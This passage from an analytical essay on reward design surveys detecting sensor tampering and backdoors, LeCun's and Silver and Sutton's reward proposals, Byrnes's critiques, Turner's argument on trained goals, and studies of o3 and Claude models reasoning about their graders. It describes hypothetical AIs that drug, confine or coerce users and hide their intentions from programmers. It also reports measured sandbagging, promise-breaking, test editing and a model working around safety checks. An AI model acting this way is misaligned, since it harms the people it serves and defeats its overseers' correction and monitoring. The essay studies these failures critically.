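| Texts rewritten under a list of rules | Whether one rule applied | The same probe beat the baselines, but not by enough to match training on the true answers |
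| Programs with test cases | Whether the program is correct | No technique beat the baselines |

For the first two data sets, the paper is inconsistent about how close the best techniques came to matching a detector trained on the true answers. The last data set most resembles a problem programmers already have, but its models predicted the measurements poorly. Neither of the last two data sets contains botched tampering that leaves strong evidence. All four data sets consist of fixed examples, so no AI was trying to evade the detectors.

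In a post about the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers guess that tampering is the most important and tractable case of eliciting latent knowledge. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that people can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. A program can separately check a diamond's shine and hardness, but it is less clear what three independent measures of an old woman's contentment would be.

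A related method looks for unusual reasons behind an ordinary result. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal explanation for a camera image of a safe diamond, then testing whether it still applies to a new image. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried simpler detectors on "quirky" language models, which behave differently depending on whether the name Alice or Bob appears in the prompt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports detectors that separate the two kinds of behaviour well on some tasks but not on all. On tasks other than arithmetic, EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports much worse results for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, which had the same training. The Llama model's internal activity differed less between Alice and Bob prompts.

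*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the best recent figures. Its method makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how the network's error on each input rises and falls. Errors on two inputs tend to move together if the inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, so an input whose error does not move with those of trusted examples is suspicious. On language models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, the method scored at least 0.98 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. It worked even when the attacker had disguised the model's internal activity.

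A backdoor is easier to isolate than most sensor tampering would be, because it is a separate mechanism that the trusted examples never use. A robot that plans to fool a camera may use the same planning ability it uses to plan lunch. Keenan and colleagues did not test tampered sensors.

Another approach checks a suspicious reading against the effects that the reported event would have. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates faulty measurements from real changes in how a system works. If a monitor shows that the resident's heart has stopped while she is walking to the kitchen, the monitor is wrong, but if she has collapsed, the reading is probably right. To get past this check, an agent would have to falsify the effects as well as the reading.

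### What the reward should refer to

In Roger and colleagues' programs, the diamond is safe if a diamond object is still in the vault's list after all the code has run. This check fully determines whether the diamond is safe, so they can use it to grade a detector. Nobody has an equivalent check for whether a person is well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs can remove the incentive to tamper without settling how to specify a good reward function.

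A value learner is meant to fill this gap by inferring what people want from what they do. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises the usual method, which models a person as a reinforcement learning agent with their own reward function. People value many things only because they believe those things lead to something else. A model that combines everything a person values into a single reward can't separate these things from what the person wants for its own sake.

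Suppose the resident walks to the post office every morning, and the care robot concludes that she values the walk. She actually goes to see an old friend who works at the counter. When the friend retires, the robot still takes her there each day. It is wrong about what she values, even though its camera is clean and it knows exactly where she is.

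## LeCun's social drives and Silver and Sutton's measured signals

A robot's designer can decide in advance what it will find rewarding, so that it doesn't have to guess what people want. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposes building in a liking for human company and praise. David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, the textbook author, would measure signals such as sleep and heart rate and use the user's satisfaction to set how much each one counts toward the reward. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give such agents safe motives, argues that both designs would reward terrible treatment of people.

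### A cost for discomfort

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to keep its "discomfort" low. He measures discomfort as a cost, so a low cost corresponds to a high reward. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, s. A world model predicts how that state would change if the agent acted, and a module called the actor proposes actions. The cost module then scores each state:

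C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) measures the agent's current discomfort, using a function that the designer fixes permanently. The trainable critic (TC) predicts future intrinsic cost, so it serves as a value function.

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the states they would lead to, and the cost module adds up the cost of those states. The actor changes the actions until it can't lower the total. The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the new state and plans again. The critic learns from memory by predicting, from a past state, the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded some time later. A few months earlier, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had listed the critic's training as an open question.

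LeCun devotes only a few lines to his suggestions for social drives. The intrinsic cost would fall when the agent is with people, talks to them, gets praise from them or perceives their joy, and it would rise when they are in pain. Other terms would cover the agent's own pain, hunger and curiosity. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

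The intrinsic cost isn't entirely immutable, though. It is a weighted sum, IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s), where one term might measure the pain of people nearby and another the robot's battery level. A separate module, the configurator, adjusts the weights uᵢ to suit the task. Unless the designer also sets a minimum for each weight, the configurator could reduce the weight on human pain to zero.

LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the agent's estimate of the state as input, so it resembles the belief-based reward that Everitt and colleagues studied. It offers the same protection against a photograph placed over the camera lens.

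### Company, praise and a heroin drip

LeCun doesn't say how to turn these drives into code, so Byrnes (2023) had to guess in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In his version, people watch video from a robot acting more or less at random. They score each frame out of 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers combine the scores, with a minus sign for pain, and train a neural network to predict the result for any frame. They freeze this network and put it in the intrinsic cost module. The result is much like Hibbard's recogniser, with company and praise added.

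Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. He gives this scene 10 out of 10 for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 0 for pain. The table compares it with three invented scenes involving the resident whom the care robot looks after.

| Scene | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Total | Total if pain counts five times |
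|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary afternoon at home | 6 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 23 | 19 |
| The resident visits her daughter without the robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot blocks the door so that she can't go | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 12 | −4 |
| The resident lies strapped to a bed, drugged and grateful | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A drive for company gives the robot a reason to keep the resident alive, but also to stop her from leaving. With equal weights, the robot scores 12 by blocking the door and 0 by letting her go. Her pleasure at seeing her daughter doesn't count because the robot isn't there to perceive it, though it could follow her. If pain counts five times as much, the robot scores higher by letting her leave. Rewarding a machine only for company that people want, as Hibbard suggests, would have a similar effect.

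Changing the weights does not solve the problem of the heroin drip. That scene already has the highest possible score on everything that counts in its favour and the lowest on the one thing that counts against it, so no other scene can score higher overall.

Byrnes admits that his scores are uncertain. Someone who saw people strapped to beds might well score their joy at 0, but the training video contains no such scene, so the network has to extrapolate. A single frame also doesn't show how a situation came about. A patient who thanks a nurse for morphine after an operation deserves a high score, but a drugged prisoner could look much the same.

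Byrnes also doesn't claim that an AI would want whatever scores highest. He has no wish to try heroin, just as Hibbard has no wish to try methamphetamine. He explains that in people, learned expectations can outweigh an innate reward.

LeCun's agent has less of this protection. Its planner applies the intrinsic cost directly to predicted states, so if the world model can predict grateful people in beds, the agent can find out how low the cost would be without trying the plan. The critic could still raise the plan's total cost, but only if it has learned to predict high costs from similar plans.

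### Why searching makes the errors worse

Byrnes's version depends on two trained networks generalizing correctly to new situations. The frozen classifier has to extend people's scores to everything the AI perceives later, and the critic has to extend the intrinsic costs recorded so far to plans the AI hasn't yet carried out. Machine-learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and Byrnes argues that this AI would seek out inputs on which its own networks fail.

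His example for the classifier is an AI that enjoys films of happy people because they happen to trigger the network. The AI starts making its own films, and while adjusting the settings in iMovie, it finds a texture that produces extremely high scores. It plays the result on a loop, and anyone who might switch off the film becomes an obstacle to its goal.

The critic has the same weakness with plans. Suppose, for illustration, that it badly overrates one plan in 10,000. An agent that compares ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding an overrated one. An agent that compares 100,000 is almost certain to find one, and will choose it because it looks better than the others. LeCun's agent can also search more efficiently than at random, because all its modules are differentiable and the actor can calculate which small changes to a plan would lower the cost most. Researchers use the same kind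 of calculation to make images that fool a classifier.

Experience can correct the critic, because when a plan turns out badly, the intrinsic cost is high and the critic learns to predict that cost next time. This correction is soon enough if the plan broke a vase, but too late if it copied the AI onto other computers. Experience can't correct the classifier, which is part of the intrinsic cost, because LeCun requires that cost to stay fixed.

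A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the AI's internal description of the world, not raw video, and LeCun's paper supports this. With a good description, the AI would know that the film was only on a screen, so the film would lose its appeal. But the people in the beds would be no safer, because they really are there and thanking it.

Byrnes replied that the change might make the classifier more reliable but would make its training examples harder to label. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right score may depend on whether the AI is representing the comfort or the distress, and people can't easily tell. The AI's internal description also changes as it learns, while the cost function that reads it has to stay fixed. Another commenter proposed slowing the learning so that people could keep up, perhaps so much that the AI's most abstract concepts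 would hardly change in five years. That would be hard to combine with LeCun's hope for machines that learn as quickly as people do.

Byrnes sees a separate danger in the drives that have nothing to do with people. If an AI with a hunger drive suspects that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to take control of its own power supply. A simple robot with the same drive would only go to its charger. Byrnes argues that removing hunger and pain from the design wouldn't be enough, because the AI probably needs curiosity to learn, and having more control makes almost any long-term aim easier to achieve.

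### Rewards from wristbands and exams

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) see a weakness in training language models on experts' ratings, which are usually given before anyone has seen the results. An expert might, for example, rate a cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake. A system trained on such ratings can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens afterwards, such as whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty. A health assistant's reward could be based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results.

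A grounded reward is still observation-based, since it depends on the wristband's reading and not on the wearer's health itself.

No single signal covers everything a user might want, so Silver and Sutton suggest combining many signals on two levels. A neural network with adjustable parameters θ takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs one number, R_θ. The user also reports their satisfaction, which can be written U.

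Lower level: the agent learns the policy that earns the most R_θ.

Upper level: the system adjusts θ so that this policy leads to the highest U.

Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the reward R_θ starts as thousands of steps plus hours of sleep (the numbers are invented). A day with 12,000 steps and six hours of sleep scores 18. A day with 8,000 steps and eight hours scores 16, so the assistant recommends late walks. When the user complains of tiredness, the system triples the weight on sleep. The two days now score 30 and 32, so the assistant recommends an early night. The assistant keeps learning from the new weights after that, whereas a complaint could not change LeCun's cost, which is fixed.

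Silver thinks the same mechanism could prevent a catastrophe like the one in a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. On DeepMind's podcast, he described a system whose overall goal is human well-being and which understands people's signals of distress and happiness. It would change what it optimises once the paperclips began to distress people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers, and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

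Silver and Sutton are similarly careful in writing. They expect trial and error to correct a bad reward "often", with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They compare this to how people revise one another's targets when they see someone gaming them. They acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent works on its own for months, but add that real-world experiments take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement.

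### Forced exercise, a paint shaker and coerced praise

Byrnes replied within weeks with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), which describes how an AI could get more reward from several of these signals than their designers intended. If the reward counts steps on a tracker, the AI could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to increase their sleep, or force them to exercise forever on pain of death and stop them from switching it off. If the goal is to learn Spanish over five years, it could copy itself, steal money around the world, and bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. If the user's feedback is part of the reward, it could force them to give good feedback.

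These cases depend on very different abilities. The paint shaker case exploits a bad measurement and takes almost no intelligence. An assistant that could only send messages might do something similar by recommending knitting, if the tracker counted arm movements as steps. Silver and Sutton's design handles this fairly well, because a user who isn't getting fitter is likely to complain.

Forced exercise is much harder to carry out. The AI would have to overpower the user and keep everyone else away for as long as it kept collecting points. A weaker assistant could nag the user and set an alarm for five in the morning, but the user could turn the assistant off.

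Coerced feedback is more serious because it disables the upper level, which is supposed to correct the other failures. A mild form of it takes little ability. An assistant could ask for a rating just after complimenting the user, who might never notice the pattern.

| Failure | What the AI needs | Would the user's feedback correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from a paint shaker | Access to the tracker | Probably, once the user notices |
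| Sleep from drugs | Drugs and a way to give them | Only if the user finds out and can still object |
| Forced exercise | Power over the user and anyone who might help | Only while the user can still switch the AI off |
| A bribed examiner | Money and contact with the examiner | Not if the user is happy with the grade |
| Coerced feedback | Threats, or just good timing | No, because it falsifies the feedback |
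| Gratitude from a heroin drip | Drugs, restraints and nobody to interfere | No, because the drugged users would report satisfaction |

Silver's argument about distress therefore works for harms that people notice, dislike and can still report, such as paperclips piling up in the street. It doesn't work for a drug that makes people content, or for a plan that the AI keeps secret until nobody can stop it.

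Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to say that two levels are safer than one. He imagines a reward network that combines 100 signals, such as company profits and Facebook likes, and calls the set of possible combinations "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that a clever way of choosing among the combinations doesn't help if every one of them would lead a powerful AI to do something dangerous.

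This argument proves less than he suggests, because it assumes each combination would stay in force until the AI had done as much harm as it could. A reward for steps walked that would be disastrous after ten years might only annoy the user in its first week, and the user could change it before the disaster. The upper level can help if the user corrects the reward before the damage is done and the AI doesn't interfere with the correction.

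Byrnes has a better case on interference. If the AI cares only about the current R_θ, a complaint threatens its plans because the complaint may change θ. The AI has a reason to hide whatever the user would complain about, much as the agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid avoided the user who would have stopped rewarding it for rocks. The AI might instead aim for good feedback from the user. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton allow that human feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective. This AI would accept changes to θ, but it would have a reason to control what the user reports. Silver's argument works for a very capable AI only if the AI treats distress as evidence that it is doing something wrong. Dewey designed his value learners to use evidence this way, but a network tuned to raise satisfaction scores isn't a value learner.

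Byrnes accepts that ordinary trial and error works for now. When programmers rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, its boat went in circles, on fire, hitting targets for points. They could fix this by changing the reward or removing the targets. He expects the method to fail once an AI plans well enough to foresee that its programmers will change it and to prepare for that, for example by hiding its intentions. He thinks this failure would come rather suddenly, but he doesn't say how capable the AI would have to be. He allows that clumsy attempts at deception might come first and serve as a warning, but he thinks companies would train away the visible symptoms and carry on.

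Making the reward short-term would reduce the danger, as it does for Cohen's myopic agents, but the AI would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Byrnes's broadest claim is that an AI built this way would be like a human sociopath, cooperating only while that served its interests. He exempts the chatbots of the time because they learned to behave by imitating human writing. But Silver and Sutton's agents might also start by imitating people. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. A health assistant that discusses sleep with its user would presumably begin with human conversation. Nobody knows how much of the kindness learned by imitation would survive a thousand times as much learning from rewards. Byrnes notes that language models were already misbehaving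 more as companies gave them more reinforcement learning.

### What the three have said and built since

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to build agents that learn from experience. Silver's start-up aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, and was worth $5 billion by September 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Success at Go is weak evidence that an adjustable reward would hold up, because games come with a score that defines success and a person's fitness does not.

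Sutton, who also answered Byrnes on the social network X, had asked in a talk why people worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes pointed out that Sutton's own paper makes detailed predictions about such AIs. Byrnes invited both men to publish code for a reward function so that others could look for its flaws.

LeCun presented the same architecture at MIT in slides titled *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), describing it as a route to "steerable and safe" systems. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, said that AI needs something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea. Crest Africa quotes him as proposing AIs that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. The main guardrails he named were submission to humans and empathy, along with simpler rules such as "don't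 run people over".

A guardrail can be stronger than a drive because a strict limit rules out a plan altogether. If human pain only lowers a plan's score, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. But the AI still has to recognise when a plan breaks the limit. A lack of empathy is harder to detect than a collision, and a planner that searches many plans may find one that the detector wrongly lets through.

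LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to develop world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that current world models are still brittle, according to recent papers from his own circle. An agent with social drives would depend on such a model to predict whether its actions will cause joy or pain. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun and James Manyika discuss planning with world models at length but not social drives. LeCun says in it that even if AIs become better scientists than people, "we will still be their boss".

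In October 2026, LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. On 12 October, he repeated in Seoul that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

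A good sandbox would stop a Spanish tutor from stealing money or copying itself to other computers. It would do less to prevent failures that a bad measurement alone can cause, because an assistant has to interact with its user to be useful. The care robot can't do its job from inside a sandbox, because it has to be in the house with the resident, close enough to hear her praise it and to block the door.

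## The webcam and the smile: what goals training leaves behind

LeCun, Silver and Sutton were choosing what a machine should find rewarding. In 2022, Alex Turner took about the simplest choice a designer could make and asked what goals a robot trained that way would end up with. In his example, a person watches the robot over a webcam that it doesn't know about at first, and presses a button to reward it whenever it does something that makes the person smile. The robot's neural network has already learned a lot from existing data, and its trainers keep setting it harder tasks until it is generally intelligent.

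The reward comes at the end of a chain of events:

the robot acts → something in the room changes → the watcher enjoys it → the watcher smiles → the watcher presses the button → reward

During training, each step nearly always leads to the next, so a robot that cares about the smile gets roughly as much reward as one that cares about the button. Turner didn't claim to know which goal the robot would end up with. He expected something to go wrong, but he objected to the common reply that the robot would paralyse the watcher's face into a smile. That reply assumes that a single goal controls the trained robot and happens to match the human idea of making someone smile.

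### What a reward changes in a network

Turner illustrates his doubts in *Reward is not the optimization target* with the example of someone going out for pizza with friends. On the way, the person thinks that their friends are good company, that the shop is close and that it's time to get out a wallet. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which works out what led to it and makes those thoughts more likely next time, though none of them was about reward.

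The same can happen in a robot. REINFORCE, one of the simplest of the training methods that the essay covers, changes the network after each action by

Δw = α · R · ∇ log π(a | o)

Here w is the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and π(a | o) is the probability it gives to action a after observation o. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and α is a small step size. The reward R only sets how far the weights move. The network doesn't need R as an input, and it can learn without any concept of reward.

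Suppose the robot picks up a banana skin and the watcher smiles. The update makes the robot more likely to pick up the next banana skin it sees. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, there was no such thought for the update to strengthen. (Turner first wrote that reward reinforces whatever computation came before it. He later corrected this, because it isn't true of these methods in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.)

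Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for going to red objects as for getting reward. People often infer that a trained agent will want reward because training selects for it. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet few people make that their aim in life.

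Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value for every state, and passes the value of a rewarding state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the agent would eventually set off to get it. But the algorithm has to take every state into account, and a real robot can't try everything, because some actions would destroy it. Ring and Orseau defined their agents with the delusion box to maximise reward, so the behaviour of those agents is weak evidence about what goals a trained robot will have.

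Turner's argument defeats the inference that an agent will want reward because it was trained with reward, but it doesn't show that trained agents won't want reward. It also applies poorly to LeCun's agent, which scores its plans with a built-in cost regardless of which thoughts its training has strengthened.

One way to test whether an agent is a "reward optimizer" by Turner's definition is to offer it a choice between pizza without reward and reward without pizza. A reward optimizer reliably takes the reward.

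### Four guesses about the robot

Turner himself guessed that the robot would have a large collection of habits tied to situations. For example, it might tell a joke when it is near a person and pick up rubbish when it sees some. These habits are neither protective nor intrusive. The robot would tell its joke even to a widow at a funeral, and might tell it to someone having a heart attack.

Turner thought a more intelligent robot of this kind would leave the button alone. If it cares about tidying, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and so to tidy less. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, said such a robot would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use the button to change its values. The watcher could then no longer correct the robot, even though the robot never wanted reward.

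John Wentworth expected fewer and simpler goals, because training favours compact solutions. If a network had 100 on/off switches (an invented figure), a solution that needs 20 of them in fixed positions would leave 2^80 settings that work, while one that needs 30 would leave 2^70. The first solution has 1,024 times as many working settings, so training is more likely to find it. Wentworth thought that a general problem-solving ability aimed at a few simple goals would need fewer fixed switches than a long list of special rules. He guessed that human values also grow out of some tens of simple drives.

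On Wentworth's account, the goal could be anything compact that went along with reward almost perfectly during training, not necessarily smiles. If the goal is the smile, it is intrusive, since a good planner will find the sedative. The watcher's enjoyment would be a more protective goal, although Hibbard's problem of people altered to be easy to please remains. Others who discussed the question with Wentworth pointed out that nobody had shown that a planner with a simple goal is more compact than a bundle of habits. One thought planners would appear only when training covers many tasks, because a robot trained only on smiles gains little from general problem-solving ability.

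A third possibility is that the robot values something earlier in the chain than the smile. It starts collecting rewards long before it understands the watcher or knows there is a webcam, but it can already learn which events in the room tend to come before a reward. Suppose pursuing those events earns 90% of the possible reward. When the robot later works out what the watcher is doing, a strategy aimed at the button would earn only about 1.1 times as much, which may be too little to displace habits that have worked for years. Such a robot might want to fall over a lot, because the watcher used to laugh at that. This goal is neither protective nor intrusive, and it doesn't require a watcher. The argument is weaker for a robot that compares strategies carefully and switches to the best one.

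The last guess is that the robot wants the button. A network that has read about reinforcement learning can know that pressing the button brings reward without first pressing it by accident. Turner answered that the robot could know this without making reward its main goal, just as he knows about the reward system in his own brain but mainly cares about other things. He has since accepted that language models begin reinforcement learning with a concept of reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't make them pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

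While the watcher controls the button, a robot whose goal is to have it pressed has reason both to please the watcher and to manipulate them. Once the robot can press the button itself, it doesn't need the watcher's smile, just as the robot with the photograph didn't.

| What the robot ends up with | Kind of goal | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Habits tied to situations | Neither | In an unfamiliar house, it invents a new way to make people smile |
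| A compact goal | Intrusive if it is the smile, more protective if it is the watcher's enjoyment | It passes up an easy new way to reach the supposed goal |
| Attachment to events before the smile | Neither | It drops an old trick as soon as the trick stops amusing anyone, before any further training |
| A desire for the button | Intrusive while a person holds the button | It works just as hard when it is sure that the button is disconnected for good |

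The test in the last row is hard to run because a robot that wants reward may suspect that someone is testing it and will reconnect the button later.

### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues gave the classic demonstration of goal misgeneralization, using agents that were tiny by current standards. They trained an agent to play a video game in which it ran through a level, avoided obstacles and earned reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, often without collecting it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions this result alongside a 2018 program for diagnosing pneumonia, which had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

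The reward couldn't prevent this, as an invented example shows. Over 1,000 levels with the coin at the end, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to run right both score 1,000. If the coin were elsewhere in 20 of those levels and the runner missed it every time, the runner would score 980 and have 20 failures to learn from.

This result, like Brown and Young's mazes, supports the idea that agents become attached to events that come before the reward. But an agent trained on only one video game has no information about how its reward is computed, so the experiment can't show what a robot that has read widely would do. Moving the coin around during training may not help with such a robot. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what earns reward will score well however varied the training is, so training has no mistakes to correct.

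### Models that think about their graders

Large language models have already learned a great deal about reinforcement learning before they undergo any. During this training, a program called a grader scores their answers, for example by running tests on the code they write. The grader has the same role as the watcher with the button, and the models' written reasoning often shows whether they are thinking about the grader.

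Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the model o3 during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It became more common as training went on, in tests of both ability and behaviour. In the behaviour tests, the share of answers containing a statement that the model was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since in one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

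Later training, which included safety training, had uneven effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down the bad ones. In a programming task that is impossible to complete, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a quiz where the model learns that a high score will keep it from being released, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share of answers with misbehaviour, such as doing badly on purpose, from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

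*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the conflict to the choice of a number. The prompt asks for an even number, while an attached field hints that an odd one earns the reward. Late in training, o3 followed the hint more often than earlier. It did so even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, and sometimes even when the prompt said that following the hint would be misaligned. When the prompt warned that people would read its reasoning, the model sometimes decided this was a bluff. But it ignored the hint when the field was called "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just obeying any hint it saw.

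Written reasoning is still hard to interpret, since "to get the reward" in a model's reasoning may only mean "to do this well". *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a self-described tirade, expresses suspicion of OpenAI's examples and reviews the transcripts to check them.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They gave two copies of the model further training on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, because the model might take a preference stated in the prompt for a test. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

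The researchers gave the grader and the leaders opposing preferences because of a problem in early trials, where they changed beliefs about only one party at a time. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favored a certain style of code, concluded that the leaders must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns only what the grader likes may likewise assume that users like the same thing.

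The two copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task they could finish only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

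Loyalty to OpenAI's leaders would have produced differences in the opposite direction. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also used style questions with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, its choices changed comparatively little.

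Training that rewards cheating makes the effect larger. Redwood Research had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points after this training, compared with 2 without it.

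This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model seek its grader's approval. Most of it comes from short programming tasks, and the increase during training comes from a single run of one family of models. The extra documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. The experiment shows that the model follows the grader, but not why. The model might pursue a high score for its own sake or to protect some other aim. It also never had to choose between finishing its task and receiving a reward for nothing, as it would in Turner's pizza test.

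Højmark and colleagues summarise related findings from Anthropic about its own models. Using a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were hard to cheat on, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

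Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses to the company's staff, Mythos worked around safety checks or started helper programs with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. This looks more like an excessive habit of finishing tasks than a desire for reward. But Mythos is also unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

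### When thinking about reward pays

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to study when training would favour reasoning about reward over habits that work without it. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. The kind with the higher success rate becomes more common.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how thinking about the grader competes with the model's ordinary habits. At first, the model thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 50%, so each round of training multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. At those rates, the share reaches about 53% after ten rounds. But the ordinary habits improve with practice. If the other attempts also succeed 80% of the time after three rounds, thinking about the grader no longer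 has an advantage, and its share stays at about 4%.

The variety of tasks can decide which of these happens. A trick for tidying kitchens is little use for writing poems, but asking what the grader wants may help with both, so practice on one task can carry over to the other. *Physics of RL* finds that even a model that starts out very unlikely to think about reward will end up doing so if the tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the number of tasks needed by a fixed factor. If that factor were four, a model with a starting probability 1,000 times lower would need 64 times as many tasks.

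The result assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average, and that this skill carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. A commenter objected that the model puts no penalty on skills. Such a penalty would favour thinking about reward if that one skill carried a small penalty and could replace many separate ones, but would count against it if the separate skills were all still needed. As a commenter on the post noted, arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Nobody has yet tested the predicted line on real language models. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes another way the starting point matters, since what a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first.

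If *Physics of RL* is right, Turner's guess and the last one may apply to different robots. A robot that has only amused one person in one house can do well with jokes and tidying, but when a robot has done thousands of different jobs, each for a different person with a button, the button is what those jobs have in common.

We still wouldn't know from this how such a robot would treat people. In reply to a commenter, the post's author agreed that the model doesn't distinguish good outcomes, such as a health assistant that gives helpful advice, from bad ones, such as forced exercise. A reward-seeker could also give helpful advice. It might behave well even where no grader exists, if it got used to considering what a good grader would reward.

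### Shaping desires too little or too much

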